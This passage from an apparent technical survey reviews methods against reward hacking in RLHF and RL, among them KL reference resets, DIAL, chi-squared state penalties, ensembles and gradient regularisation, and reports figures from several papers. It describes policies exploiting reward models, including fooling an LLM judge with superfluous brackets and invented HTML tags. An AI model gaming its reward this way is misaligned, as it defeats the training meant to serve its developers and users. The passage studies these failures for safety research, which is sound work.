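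A later paper with the same first author, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), strengthens the case for moving the reference. It kept one reward model and repeatedly reset the KL reference to the current policy. This raised Pythia 1B from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent on summaries, again judged by a gold reward model, Pythia 2.8B from 68.5 to 76.4 per cent, and a small Qwen model from 54.1 to 70.2 per cent. A larger Qwen model stayed at about 82 per cent. The paper used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from OCRM, so the figures are not directly comparable, but gains this large without any reweighting suggest that the weights contributed little to OCRM's results.

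It is less clear why moving the reference helps. The policy that maximises predicted reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{lab}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Using this policy as the next reference multiplies in the exponential a second time, so two rounds have the same theoretical optimum as one round with half the penalty. Yet no single value of $\beta$ matched the performance of the resets. To find out why, Ackermann and colleagues examined training within each round. The gradient was large at first and shrank once the predicted reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model's error on the policy's current responses also fell, even though the reward model had not changed. Apparently, long training in each round leads the policy to settle on responses that the reward model scores more accurately. On a set of chatbot instructions,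 however, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for one model size and worse for two.

### Adapting to unlabelled responses

Importance weighting uses the new policy only to compute probabilities. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) also uses responses sampled from it. The method, DIAL, trains the reward model on the labelled comparisons while pushing its internal representations of labelled and unlabelled responses towards the same distribution. A second network, the critic, estimates the distance between the two sets of representations, and the reward model is trained to reduce it. For example, if good English and Korean answers have similar representations, a reward model trained on English labels should also work in Korean.

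In one test, on questions about legal advice, a reward model trained on English comparisons picked the better Korean answer 60 per cent of the time. Adding unlabelled Korean answers raised this to 68 per cent, close to the 69 per cent reached with Korean labels. The method achieved much less of the improvement that labels gave when the labelled and unlabelled data differed in more than language. A reward model trained on labelled fragments of student essays had a correlation of 0.52 with human scores for whole essays. Adding unlabelled whole essays raised the correlation to 0.58, while labelled ones gave 0.86.

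Wu and Choudhury also tried DIAL during reinforcement learning. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 227 questions that sound harmful but that a model should answer, such as how to kill a Python process. After each pass of policy training, they sampled one response per question and adapted the reward model to those samples. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions, although they show this only in graphs. The question set is small and each response either complies or refuses, which makes it easy to find what old and new responses have in common.

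Matching the distributions becomes harmful when the share of good responses changes. Suppose half of the labelled responses are good, but only 10 per cent of the new ones are, because the policy has begun to exploit the reward model. A perfect match gives half of the new responses the representations of good labelled ones, so at least 40 per cent of the new responses get undeserved high scores. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a related failure, in which the reward model matches the two sets using a shortcut and carries over a false rule. They recommend more varied unlabelled data, but that would not help here because the two sets would still have different shares of good responses.

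### Penalties on actions and on visited states

A KL penalty is the usual way to keep the policy near the labels. In the OCRM experiments with Pythia 1B, the penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0.05. In the best policy under this penalty, each extra point of predicted reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A response that the old policy would write once in a billion attempts therefore needs a predicted reward only about 1.04 points higher to become as likely as one the old policy almost always gave. The penalty works as well as it does partly because training seldom reaches this optimum.

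Computing the penalty also requires samples from the current policy, but they don't need labels. Direct Preference Optimization doesn't use such samples, and Song and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between its policy and the reference can be infinite. Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty computed on fresh unlabelled responses. On summarisation, HyPO beat Direct Preference Optimization in GPT-4 evaluations, and its policy stayed closer to the reference.

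Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose two changes to the penalty. The first is to replace the KL divergence, which can stay small while a few probability ratios become enormous, with the $\chi^2$ divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{lab}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{lab}}}-1\right].$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence averages the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's, while the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. If the new policy gives a response half the time and the old policy gave it once in a billion attempts, that response adds about 10 to the KL divergence and about 250 million to the $\chi^2$ divergence.

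The second change is to compare the states that the policies visit instead of the actions they choose. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that answers one question, but they can be very different over many steps. Consider a careful driver who leaves the road with a probability of 0.01 per cent at each step and never returns, and a new policy that does so with a probability of 1 per cent. On the road, the KL divergence between their choices is only 0.036 per step, but with $\gamma=0.99$, the share of discounted time spent off the road rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. A heavier action penalty could also have kept the car on the road, but it would have penalised a change in steering just as much when it led to no new states.

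Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a policy decides how much insulin to give. The reward it trains on puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policy learns to give slightly less insulin at each step than the original policy, but the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range.

They also prove a guarantee for penalties on visited states. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between predicted and true reward over the states and actions of the original policy, and measure each reward in its standard deviations there. Then

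$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{predicted gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2$ now compares visits to states and actions. With a correlation of 0.8, a predicted gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the policy has to move to a divergence of 4 for the same predicted gain, the lower limit is −0.25 and the guarantee is gone. The result requires that the new policy never do anything that had zero probability under the original one.

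A developer can't compute visitation frequencies directly in a large environment, so the method trains a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the original policy's. Tien and colleagues' robot policies exploited a penalty of this kind. Laidlaw and colleagues keep retraining the discriminator as the policy changes, which should make the penalty harder to exploit. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in four of their five environments.

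| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| $\chi^2$ on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Without a penalty, the traffic policy held cars on the slip roads so that those already on the motorway could go faster. The glucose result is the most persuasive, because the action penalty prevented a disastrous policy but did not improve on the original one, while the penalty on visited states came close to training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, every penalised policy fell far short of what was possible with the true reward. The difference on chat is smaller than the variation between runs with the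 KL penalty. Only the chat task used a learned reward model, and the other rewards were simplified formulas written by hand.

### Pessimism and ensembles

A penalty on distance treats all unfamiliar states alike, while *pessimism* charges for doubt about the reward. If a developer knows a margin $b$ for each state and action that is at least as large as the reward model's error there, the policy can maximise $\hat r-b$ instead of $\hat r$. This lowered reward never exceeds the true one, so no bad policy can look better than it is, and

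$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[b].$$

As in Pace and colleagues' bound, only the states that the best policy visits matter.

Nobody knows the error margin $b$ for a neural reward model, so developers subtract a multiple of the disagreement between models in an ensemble, as Pace and colleagues do, or take the ensemble's lowest score. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling*, several groups had shown by 2024 that training on such ensembles produces better policies. One of those groups, Eisenstein and colleagues, wrote in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

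Taking the lowest score from several reward models works when only some of the models are wrong. If three models score nonsense at 6, 1 and −2, and a plain answer at 2.5, 2.6 and 2.4, the nonsense loses, −2 to 2.4. But if all three have learned from the same labels that longer is better, they may score a padded answer at 3.0, 3.2 and 2.8, and it still beats the plain one, 2.8 to 2.4.

Ackermann and colleagues look for a warning sign that needs only one reward model. If two nearly identical responses get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong, because the true reward should change gradually. They therefore maximise

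$$\hat J(\theta)-\kappa\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \hat J(\theta)\big\|^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\hat J$ is the predicted reward and $\kappa$ sets the strength. A steep gradient means that small changes to the policy alter the score a lot, so the second term steers the policy away from narrow peaks. It does not tie the policy to its starting point. On the chatbot instructions, where moving the KL reference had not helped reliably, this *gradient regularisation* beat the KL penalty at all three model sizes, by 59.2 to 52.8 per cent at the largest.

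Gradient regularisation also helped when another language model acted as judge. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on school mathematics using scores from a judge of the same size, which could see the correct answers. Without any penalty, the model's accuracy on test problems fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. It reached 55.5 per cent with a KL penalty and 67.8 per cent with gradient regularisation. In runs with a smaller model, policies learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags.

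Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method may favour a region where the reward model is wrong but flat. This could happen with the errors that ensembles miss. For example, there is no narrow peak for the method to avoid if a reward model scores all grass like road or adds a little reward for every extra sentence.

These comparisons also used information that a developer without new labels would not have. Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, and Ackermann and colleagues used their trusted judge to choose strengths and, on the chatbot task, to decide when to stop training. A poor choice of strength or stopping point can reduce performance by more than the difference between methods. A developer who expects to run out of labelling budget should therefore save a few hundred judgements for evaluating the trained policies.

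### Two rewards that fit the same labels

All these methods rely on an assumption about the reward of any state that nobody has labelled. In the racing game, suppose road is worth 1 per step and no labelled state includes grass. Grass might be a permitted shortcut worth 2, or it might be worth −1. The labels, importance weights and unlabelled trajectories are the same either way, so any method that uses only these must train the same policy.

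If that policy spends a share $g$ of its time on grass, it loses $1-g$ per step when grass is good and $2g$ when grass is bad. The worst-case loss is smallest at $g=1/3$, where the policy loses about 0.67 per step in either case. Penalties and pessimism lead to $g=0$, which loses nothing if grass is bad and 1 per step if it is good. That is sensible when leaving the road could wreck the car, but it still means choosing which mistake to risk, and one label on a picture of grass would have made that choice unnecessary.
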